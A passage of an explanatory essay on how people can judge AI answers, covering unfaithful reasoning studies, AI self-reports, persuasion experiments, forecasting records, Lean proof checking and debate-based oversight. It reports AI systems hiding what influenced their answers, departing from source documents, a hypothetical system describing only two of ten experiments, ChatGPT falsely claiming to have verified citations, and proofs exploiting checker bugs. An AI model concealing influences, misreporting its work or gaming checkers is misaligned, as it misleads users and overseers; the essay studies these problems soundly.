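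*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers planted text in the models' reasoning. The planted text reliably changed the answers, but the models seldom disclosed its influence. When the planted reasoning was blatantly bad, Qwen3-235B disclosed it in only 17.9% of cases.

These percentages depend partly on how researchers measure faithfulness. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an overall faithfulness of 69.7% when a language model judged the reasoning and 82.6% with a different automatic method. It also found that models acknowledged hints more often in their reasoning than in their final answers, so users who read only the answer see less of what influenced it. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained to reason at length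 are more faithful than others, but far from perfect.

A system may also depart from a document it is supposed to follow. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classified the written reasoning of three models on one group of source documents. In 65.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet's reasoning included an argument that the source was misinformation, and the model then gave an output that departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning this in its reasoning. Someone who asks for a summary of a medicine leaflet could therefore receive the model's own view of the medicine instead of what the leaflet says.

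A system could also misdescribe work it has just done. Suppose a researcher has a system run ten experiments on a new method. Two succeed, and the system's write-up describes only those two. Anyone who read only the write-up would think the method better than it was, and would need all ten results to correct that impression.

An unfaithful explanation doesn't mean that the answer is wrong. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that unfaithfulness at the answer step was associated with uncertainty about the answer, but not consistently with whether the answer was correct. If a user believes the warning about the two medicines because the system has done well in tests, learning that its explanation was unfaithful only slightly weakens their reason to believe it. But if they believed it because the explanation was convincing, they lose much of that reason, though any facts in the explanation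 that they can look up are still useful.

### Reports about inner states

Researchers who plant a hint know what the model should have mentioned, but nobody has an independent measurement to compare with outputs like "I find this problem interesting" or "I am not conscious".

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, investigated where such statements come from using two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers had published the training texts and intermediate versions. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the text that the models learned from first, but common in the much smaller set of sample conversations that developers later used to train OLMo 2 as an assistant. Further training on people's preferences then suppressed claims to be conscious. Even so, when asked to write its own diary, the finished model described an ordinary human day.

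Šekrst sets two conditions for such a statement to be evidence of what it reports. The reference condition is that the statement must be about the machine that produced it. A model that has only learned to continue text fails this condition, because its "I" refers to whichever human character the text suggests. The causation condition is that the statement must depend on the state it reports. The trained models' statements changed with the wording and format of the question, and Šekrst found no sign that they depended on an inner state. By the same argument, a model's denial that it is conscious is no better as evidence than its claim to be conscious.

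Children also learn to say "it hurts" from other people, but they come to say it mostly when something hurts, which is what the causation condition requires. Their example therefore doesn't make it unfair to reject a system's report because it learned the words in training. The more serious limitation is that Šekrst's models had at most 1.4 billion adjustable values, far fewer than today's leading systems, so the results may not hold for those systems.

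Petruzella describes a similar problem as a "credibility trap". Whatever developers train a system to say about its inner states, the training gives people a reason to doubt it. But Petruzella also accuses people of inconsistency, because they treat AI systems as informants about history or law and take "I'm uncertain about this" seriously because it is useful, yet dismiss reports of feelings, which might create moral obligations. Petruzella asks people only to evaluate these reports without prejudice, not to believe them.

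The charge is fair against anyone who quotes a system's denials as proof but dismisses its claims. It is weaker against people who doubt both. Researchers can check a system's "I'm uncertain" against how often it is wrong, and its answer about two medicines against clinical evidence, but they have no such check for a report of a feeling. Petruzella accepts that this difference is real but considers it less decisive than it first appears. It still seems a good enough reason to give reports of feelings little weight for now, as long as people would change their minds if a way of checking them were found.

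### Checks that don't depend on the system's word

Interpretability research studies the activity inside a model and can sometimes show that the model's account of itself is wrong. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model partly used something like a memorized table for adding numbers near 36 to numbers near 60. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

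Another method is to train a small program, called a probe, to estimate from a model's internal activity whether its answer is correct. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes experiments that removed evidence from a forecasting question or added misleading evidence, then compared the change in the probe's estimate with the change in the model's stated probability. Used this way, a probe could detect an influence that the written reasoning leaves out. But the method doesn't extend easily to reports of experience, because researchers train and test such probes on questions with known answers, and nobody has a set of machine feelings labelled as real or absent.

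Current tools also help less with everyday behaviour than these examples suggest. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in ordinary use and found its causes by editing the prompts. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only one of 30. They then asked another AI system to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Three tools for reading internal activity didn't improve its predictions, although in earlier studies such tools had helped uncover behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

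Karvonen and colleagues had more success training models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers. The trained models also improved on kinds of questions that weren't in their training. This suggests that a system's reports about itself could build up a track record like its reports about anything else, provided somebody runs the edited prompts and compares the results with the predictions.

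Users can try a rough version of this. Suppose a user mentions that an aunt takes both medicines without trouble, and the system answers that they are safe. The user can ask again in several new conversations, with and without mentioning the aunt. If the system calls the medicines safe only when the question mentions her, the mention is influencing the answer, even if the system's explanation discusses only the liver.

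## How a non-expert can judge a source that knows more

People who can't see how an AI system works can still look for outward signs that its answers are good, as they do when they choose a doctor. Plato raised a difficulty with this in his dialogue *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The user in the medicine case asks the system because they know no pharmacology, which also makes it hard for them to judge its answer.

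### Relying on experts

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of the carburettor. No one has time to gather the evidence for all such beliefs, and a layperson often couldn't assess or even understand it. Hardwig thinks the beliefs can be rational anyway, because a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons. He even thinks that a patient whose doctors disagree shouldn't read up on the problem and make their own diagnosis.

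It is less clear how a layperson gets good reasons to believe an expert. Hardwig thinks asking the right questions exposes only the more obvious quacks. A patient can ask their doctor which cardiologist is best, but then they are relying on two experts instead of one. Hardwig also holds that a chain like this must end with someone who has the evidence. An AI system's answer may have no such person behind it, so its user instead needs reason to think the system is usually right about such questions.

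Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who has to choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice could try to settle the question themselves, but *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls this extremely unpromising, since the experts have had training that the novice lacks. Goldman instead asks what evidence a novice could have about the experts, and lists five kinds:

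1. the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's;
2. whether other experts agree;
3. how people who know the field rate the two experts, including their formal credentials;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

Magnus lists five methods that people use to decide whether to believe a claim they find online:

1. authority, or whether the claim comes from an established source;
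2. plausibility of style, or whether it reads as if an expert wrote it;
3. plausibility of content, or whether it fits what the reader already knows;
4. calibration, or testing the source on parts of the subject that the reader already knows;
5. sampling, or consulting several sources and believing only what more than one of them supports.

Magnus argues that chatbots undermine all of these methods, except that a ridiculous claim is still a good reason for doubt. The argument is mainly about chatbots that answered from their training text alone, so parts of it no longer apply.

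Goldman also distinguishes experts from people who merely have a reputation for expertise. Massaguer Gómez, in *Do we perceive Large Language Models as Epistemic Experts?*, suggests that chatbots already have that reputation. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems can be real experts, because expertise requires understanding. The user in the medicine case doesn't need to settle whether AI systems can be experts, but does need some evidence besides the chatbot's reputation.

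### Skill in argument

Much of what experts say in support of their views is as hard for a novice to check as the views themselves. Someone who can't tell whether two medicines are safe together probably can't tell whether one slows the other's removal from the blood. But Goldman points out that a novice can still notice how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman is warier of quick, smooth answers, because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

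Magnus explains why an expert's way of talking is evidence of expertise. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish fluency in the language of a subject from the ability to contribute to it. In people the two tend to go together, because it is hard to learn to talk like a physicist without learning some physics. Language models break this connection, because developers train them to produce text that reads like expert writing. This part of Magnus's argument still holds, because the wrong answers of current systems are still fluent, even though these systems are right more often than those of 2023.

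*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence that skill in argument is a poor guide. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human.

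The AI systems moved people's ratings further than any group of humans. They beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

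The AI systems and the humans argued for the same positions, so being on the right side can't explain why the AI systems were more persuasive. Their advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they supplied. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI system to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against the AI. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

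People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues used software to check the persuaders' claims against the web. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and how strongly people felt their partner had "lied or made things up" was 0.05, where 0 means no relation. The feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A confident tone doesn't explain the AI systems' success, since they used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, though they also hedged less.

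Unlike in the medicine case, the researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade, and the topics were political, so people may have been judging the overall case more than each fact. Someone holding two pill bottles might read more carefully, but careful reading wouldn't give them the pharmacology they lack. They would still be unwise to believe a system because it had an answer to every objection. Goldman's sign works for people because it is hard for them to produce a good-looking reply to every point without knowing the subject, but a language model can do this easily.

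A long answer with a dozen supporting facts should reassure the user no more than a short one, unless they check some of the facts. They could instead ask which fact matters most and where to find it, then look it up.

### Agreement among sources

If a second expert agrees with the first, a novice seems to have more reason to believe them both. Goldman shows that this isn't always so, with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but hearing from a thousand of them adds nothing to hearing from him. In general, if expert *X* believes *p*, then expert *Y*'s agreement is further evidence for *p* only if

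P(*Y* believes *p* | *X* believes *p*, and *p* is true) > P(*Y* believes *p* | *X* believes *p*, and *p* is false).

Suppose one pharmacist warns against combining two medicines, and a colleague would agree 95% of the time if the warning were right and 20% of the time if it were wrong. The colleague's agreement multiplies the odds that the warning is right by 4.75. If the colleague repeats whatever the first pharmacist says, both figures are 100% and the odds stay the same. They also stay the same if the colleague agrees 40% of the time whether the warning is right or wrong.

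The philosopher David Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that copied opinions aren't always worthless and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. He is right that copying can be informative if the followers choose well. A colleague who defers only to pharmacists with excellent records gives the customer some evidence about the pharmacist. But that colleague is also less likely to follow someone who makes mistakes, so the inequality holds and Goldman's formula gives the right result.

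Repeating a question, whether to one chatbot or several, exposes many invented answers, though not errors that several systems share. Magnus is therefore too pessimistic in thinking that it is little better than asking once. Magnus also asks why anyone who plans to consult traditional sources should bother with a chatbot. One reason is that a chatbot with a search tool can find a source the user wouldn't have known to look for.

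When an AI system cites a source, the user has to open it to check that it is genuine. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and received the reply that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it couldn't access. Current systems can consult databases, so their citations are much better evidence than those were. But a user who asks the system whether its citations are genuine, instead of following the links, repeats the lawyer's mistake.

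### Credentials and interests

Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be an authority because it has a model of what people say and no independent connection to the world. A language model trained on everything people have written about chess may play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or produce a story about Bobby Fischer. Magnus would rather use a program that represents the board, and would get quotations from a database rather than from a language model's memory of texts. This is good advice, and developers have in effect followed it by giving models search and other tools, so the argument now applies only to answers generated without those tools.

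Chatbots still have nothing quite like a pharmacist's licence. Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement, because the examiners certify that the candidate has mastered what they consider fundamental. An exam covers only a small part of pharmacology, but a person who does well on it usually knows the rest too. An AI system that passes the same exam may have odd gaps elsewhere. Like test results, a credential for an AI system would also apply only to the version tested.

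A source's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A patient who can't follow the statistics can still ask who paid for a study. Magnus's list includes no similar sign, although this is one of the few that work about as well for a machine as for a person. For example, someone who knows no pharmacology can discover that a chatbot belongs to a company that sells one of the two medicines.

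Goldman warns that a bias affecting a whole field is much harder for outsiders to notice, because all the experts they might ask share it. If most developers reward their systems for pleasing users, comparing two companies' chatbots won't reveal the problem.

### Testing a source on what one already knows

A user who knows a little about medicines might ask a chatbot several questions they already know the answers to, and trust it on other questions if it does well. Magnus calls this calibration, a term that can also mean the match between a system's stated confidence and its accuracy.

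Magnus tested the 2023 version of ChatGPT on the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label from the philosophy of science that appears in only a handful of papers. When he asked about the thesis at the start of a conversation, ChatGPT answered that it had no information. But the thesis is related to a much better-known topic, the argument from inductive risk. When he asked about inductive risk first, ChatGPT often answered well. When he then asked how the thesis was related to it, ChatGPT produced several confident paragraphs that were often terrible. A reader who knew about inductive risk and used it to test ChatGPT would therefore have trusted what ChatGPT went on to invent about the thesis.

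In one of these conversations, ChatGPT said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who knows no philosophy can see that something is wrong, because the thesis's name includes Rudner and Douglas. Magnus still allows this use of plausibility. But a false answer with three matching surnames would have passed, and a novice can also reject a true answer because it sounds wrong. The user whose aunt takes both medicines, for example, may find a correct warning implausible.

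A system that searches could find the few papers that use the label, so this failure is less likely now, and starting a new conversation removes the influence of the earlier questions. A more general problem remains. Magnus observes that calibration works for ordinary sources because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did. With a language model it may not be a coincidence, because laypeople mostly know what many people have written about, and a model also learns those subjects best from its training text.

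The system in the earlier example is right 99% of the time about common medicines and 59% of the time about rare ones. A user who tests it on ten common medicines will get ten correct answers about 90% of the time, but will learn almost nothing about its accuracy on rare ones. A pharmacist knows enough to test it on rare medicines too. Calibration therefore works best for experts, who need it least, though it still helps a pharmacist decide whether to use a system for cases they don't have time to look up.

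### Track records that outcomes settle

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. Although judging an expert's past answers seems to require the expert's knowledge, a novice can sometimes do it, because a statement that only experts can assess today may be one that anybody can assess later. In 2000, few people could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Likewise, a car owner who can't diagnose a fault can tell whether the car starts after a mechanic has worked on it.

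Forecasting tournaments give AI systems this kind of record. On the website Metaculus, people and AI systems estimate the chances of events such as an election result, and they are ranked by comparing their estimates with what happened. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions, humans came first and second and an AI system from the startup Preseen came third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that in September an AI system won the Cup for the first time.

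*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual AI system.

A novice can learn something from these results without understanding Nepali politics, but they apply only to particular AI systems. A team of all 274 AI systems in Wilson's comparison lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that the leading AI forecasters are usually specialized systems and estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

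A source's ranking also depends on who it is compared with. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a system that combined Claude 4.5 Sonnet with a news search came 33rd in the spring Cup. That placed it in the top 3% compared with all 1,130 human entrants, but in the bottom half compared with the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

A source can also get a good track record by luck. If 1,000 people answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, on average about one of them would get all ten right, and that person's record would look remarkable. Goldman points out that luck is a less likely explanation for a right answer when the question has many possible answers, such as which of tens of thousands of medicines will cure a patient.

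Even a genuine track record may not carry over to other kinds of questions. Alexander thinks researchers still need to learn how well AI forecasters' success extends to less traditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. A good record on elections is even weaker evidence that an AI is reliable about drug interactions.

The medicine case also lacks the feedback that makes forecasting records useful. A user who follows a warning not to combine the two medicines never finds out whether it was correct. Taking them together and feeling fine also teaches the user little, because a dangerous combination may harm only one person in fifty. Only people who can compare many answers with clinical evidence can build a record on such questions.

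### What different users can go by

Someone who knows no pharmacology can check a system's warning about combining two medicines by opening the cited leaflet for one and seeing whether it names the other. If it does, that supports the warning. If the system had called the combination safe, a leaflet that didn't name the other medicine would be much weaker support, because it might be out of date. The reader can also look into the company's interests and any independent tests of the system.

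A nurse who knows many common drug interactions can test the system on the harder ones and notice when an explanation contradicts what they know. But if the system does well on familiar medicines, the nurse may become too confident in its answers about unfamiliar ones.

Hospitals can establish an AI system's track record, which individuals can't do. If a hospital's pharmacists check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no mistakes, the system's error rate is probably below 1% for questions like those. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise conclude that if audiences can't screen out false claims, accuracy will depend mostly on the people who build and deploy the systems. A patient who uses the hospital's system can't assess the answer but has good reasons to believe that the pharmacists have good reasons to rely on it, which is close to the position Hardwig described.

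## Checking answers one could not have found

Pharmacists can check a chatbot's answers about medicines because they could have answered many of the questions themselves. But people can also check some answers that they could never have found. Suppose someone wants two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,633. If they divide it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5, they will fail 23 times before 89 works. If a friend suggests 89 × 97, they can confirm it with one multiplication. The difference in effort grows quickly with the size of the number. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to recover such primes from their product.

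Someone who multiplies the proposed factors of a number and gets that number knows from their own arithmetic that the answer is right, so it no longer matters whether the factors came from a mathematician, a chatbot or a dream. Other true answers are harder to check. The number 8,641 is prime, for example, but someone told only that has no factors to multiply and may have to try dividing it by all 24 primes up to 89.

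The medicine case is harder still. A warning can at least be supported by a trial in which patients came to harm, while "they are safe" means that nobody has found any harm. The user cannot check either answer with a quick calculation.

### The origin of the NIST seeds

Much of the web's security relies on elliptic curves, equations that the US standards agency NIST published in 2000. Each curve depends on a "seed", a 160-digit binary number. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining them, and some people suspected it of picking seeds that produced curves only it could break. According to the best story, an NSA employee had made them from a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

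Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports a duller explanation, which its model Claude found in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes checking this with a separate program. If the generator starts from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd seed it produces is the published seed for P-256, one of the most important curves.

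This could hardly be a coincidence. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, so even 10,000 seeds per second would make only about 6 × 10¹¹ seeds. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, so the chance that an unrelated seed would be among those 6 × 10¹¹ is less than one in 10³⁶. Someone who runs the program therefore needs almost no trust in Claude.

However, the match proves only where the numbers came from. Concluding that the NSA didn't rig the curves takes a further argument, especially since the method produces about twice as many usable seeds as NIST published and nobody knows why. Valsorda counts the NSA's options. If it could choose any second in those two years and any of the first 16 candidates, it would have had about 2³⁰ possibilities, while a known proposal for exploiting the seeds relied on 2⁷⁰. That rules out the proposal, but a reader has to follow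 the reasoning as well as run a program.

People who can't run the program have to take Valsorda's word for the match. His word is unusually good evidence, because any programmer could expose a false report in an afternoon.

### Proofs that nobody can read

Mathematicians traditionally expect that a trained reader can go through a proof from beginning to end. In 1979, Thomas Tymoczko objected that nobody could do this with the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem. He imagined Martian mathematicians who learn from a genius called Simon. At first Simon gives ordinary proofs. Later he reports only that he has verified a result and that the proof is too long to write out, and the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a kind of proof. Tymoczko thought relying on the computer was a similar appeal to authority, whereas Burge, as described earlier, thought mathematicians could accept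 the printout by default.

Some proofs by people are also too long for anyone to go through. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite systems of symmetries, and mathematicians have a complete list of them. As Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) recounts, the original proof that the list is complete fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Each mathematician had to rely on the others' word for most of the proof.

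In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked version, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 24 days under the direction of its staff. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the most serious one was in a key 1986 proof, which relied on a claim to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem itself is true, but Axiom had to prove it another way. So for forty years mathematicians had believed a true theorem partly because of a faulty proof.

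The new version has 43.1 million lines, so nobody is likely to read all of it either. It is better than "Simon says" because a program has checked every step.

### What Lean checks

Axiom wrote its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Ordinary proofs leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. Lean's software expands a proof into a full chain of small steps, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. If a proof uses a theorem about odd numbers, for example, it must also prove that the number in question is odd. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the whole proof, however convincing it sounds. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the kernel checked every logical step of Axiom's version.

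Georges Gonthier had already used a similar program, Coq, to check a proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005. This answered part of Tymoczko's objection, because mathematicians no longer had to trust a program written for this one theorem, only a general checker they had also used on many other proofs.

Readers still have to trust that the formal statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on a blog about Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is fairly harmless, since no correct checker would accept a proof of the false statement. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. If someone accidentally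 required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof that had no bearing on Fermat's equation.

The formal statement may also differ from the claim being checked. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but someone who had heard only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think it did.

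Even the statement of the classification of finite simple groups is long. It depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of most of the 26 exceptional groups that belong to no infinite family. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that they are right. The proof is good evidence that the definitions don't leave out a group, because if they did, the claim that the list is complete would be false and should be impossible to prove. But a definition that let in too many groups would make the claim easier to prove, so somebody still needs to read the definitions.

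### A shorter statement

OpenAI's result about matrix multiplication shows how much a short statement helps. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the schoolbook way of multiplying two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*³ multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of *n* that any method can approach as the tables grow. By 2024, mathematicians had shown that it is at most about 2.371, and many expected the true value to be 2. OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. For tables with 10,000 rows, that means about a billion steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors.

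*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the formal statement as short and readable. The statement lists the permitted operations, counts each as one unit, and requires the output to equal the product exactly. A specialist could check in one sitting that it matches what people mean by the exponent, without reading any of the proof.

The formal statement still differs slightly from the paper's because it doesn't allow division. Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that excluding division doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems. Someone who cites Lean for the paper's full theorem is therefore also relying on Strassen's argument.

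People have also confirmed part of the result in the traditional way. Rafael Pass found an independent proof that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, gives a method that achieves it. Other people can examine and try out a method, just as they can check the factors of 8,633. The proof that no method can do better cannot be checked by trying one out, because it concerns every possible method, so readers depend more heavily on Lean for that half. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports rebuilding part of OpenAI's Lean files, which then passed two different checkers.

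OpenAI has withdrawn three of its papers because of a sign error. None of the three had been formalized.

### The axioms and the checker

Every proof starts from assumptions, and Lean can list the ones that a theorem uses. Normally there are at most three, which Lean's reference manual describes as standard and harmless. One is a version of the axiom of choice, which allows mathematicians to pick one element from each set in any collection of non-empty sets. The list also shows gaps in the proof, because Lean records any step the writer skipped as an extra assumption.

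*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) compares Lean's rules with the usual axioms of set theory plus the assumption that infinitely many infinite sets of a certain enormous size exist. For a large class of statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, Lean can prove exactly what this set theory can. So mathematicians who accept that set theory have no special reason to worry that Lean's rules allow it to prove something false.

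The checker is also a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 someone published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean's kernel accepted. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a bug in the kernel. It also passed a version of an independent checker that was a week out of date and had a different bug. The developers fixed the kernel bug soon after they heard of it.

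Two checkers protect very well against accidents. If each would miss one faulty proof in 1,000, and their mistakes are unrelated, both would miss only one in a million. But this calculation doesn't apply when someone adapts a proof until both checkers accept it. Lean's manual therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. For these it recommends a tool that compares the proof with a separately written statement and allows only approved axioms. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports having seen no AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless somebody asked it to, so the danger is mostly hypothetical so far, though the precaution is sensible.

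Lean now comes with several additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, has been proved never to accept a contradiction, provided that the set theory behind the proof is consistent. Mathematicians used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, notes that the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and that bugs could remain in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. Relying on a checker therefore still requires some trust, but far less than believing 43.1 million lines on an AI system's word.

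### When the answer key is wrong

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. Chandra and colleagues' *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers were at first counted as wrong because the human solutions contained mistakes.

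When the answer key and a model disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and which is more likely to be wrong depends on how reliable each is. Suppose the key to 1,000 problems contains 40 mistakes, a model makes 20, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 59 times, and in about 39 of those cases only the key will be wrong. An older model that gets half of the problems wrong will disagree with the key about 520 times, and only the key will be wrong in about 20 of those cases. It was once reasonable to mark a model wrong whenever it disagreed with the key, but when a model makes fewer mistakes than the key, a disagreement is a reason to check the key.

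However, rechecking only the disagreements can raise the model's score but never lower it, because nobody rechecks a wrong answer that matches a wrong key. Researchers can correct for this bias by also rechecking a random sample of the answers that match.

Disagreements between two solutions are at least useful for finding mistakes. Redoing a whole calculation to check an answer that cost $3 might take a physicist a day. But if two solutions agree until line 14, where they differ by a factor of 2, the physicist needs to examine only that line.

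### Debate between two models

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei built a method on a similar idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models give different answers to a question and take turns arguing in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards each model for winning. The three researchers hoped it would be harder to defend a falsehood than to expose one.

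Suppose the judge wants the sum of 1,024 numbers but has time to look up only one of them. One model answers 51,300 and the other 51,290. The judge asks each for the subtotals of the two halves of the list. Since their totals differ, their subtotals must differ for at least one half, and the judge asks them to split that half in the same way. After ten rounds, their answers differ on a single number, which the judge looks up. If one model has answered correctly throughout, the lookup shows which one.

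The main experiments in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Two language models debated each question, one arguing for the correct answer and the other for an incorrect one. They could quote the story, and software marked the quotations that appeared in it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. When weaker language models were the judges, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

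Some of that improvement came from hearing about the story at all. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, made a fairer comparison, using people as debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can quote an awkward passage that a single adviser could leave out. This may also be why Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, even though Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were very bad at noticing a single persuader's false claims.

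Debate doesn't always help. Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people written arguments and counterarguments about stories and found no improvement. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the tests to subjects such as mathematics and logic, with language models as judges. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser equally likely to argue for either answer. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters and was only less capable, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

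This limitation is serious for the user in the medicine case, who lacks both information and pharmacological skill. Two systems could usefully debate whether a leaflet warns against the combination, since the user can read the passage they quote. But if they debated how the liver breaks down each medicine, the user might be no better at picking the winner than at answering the question.

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described another weakness, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater might present 30 plausible steps, one of them false, without knowing which one it is. An honest opponent might know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the false step either. A judge who examined one step at random would have a 1 in 30 chance of picking the false one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a version of debate in which the opponent instead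 estimates how likely each step is to be true. They proved that it can overcome the problem under certain assumptions, but because the proof is about ideal debaters, it is weaker evidence than a trial with real ones.

### Solutions that are easier to check

A different approach is to train a model to write answers that a weaker judge can check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) did this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using school mathematics problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The researchers rewarded a larger model, the prover, sometimes for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions and sometimes for getting it to accept wrong ones. They then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

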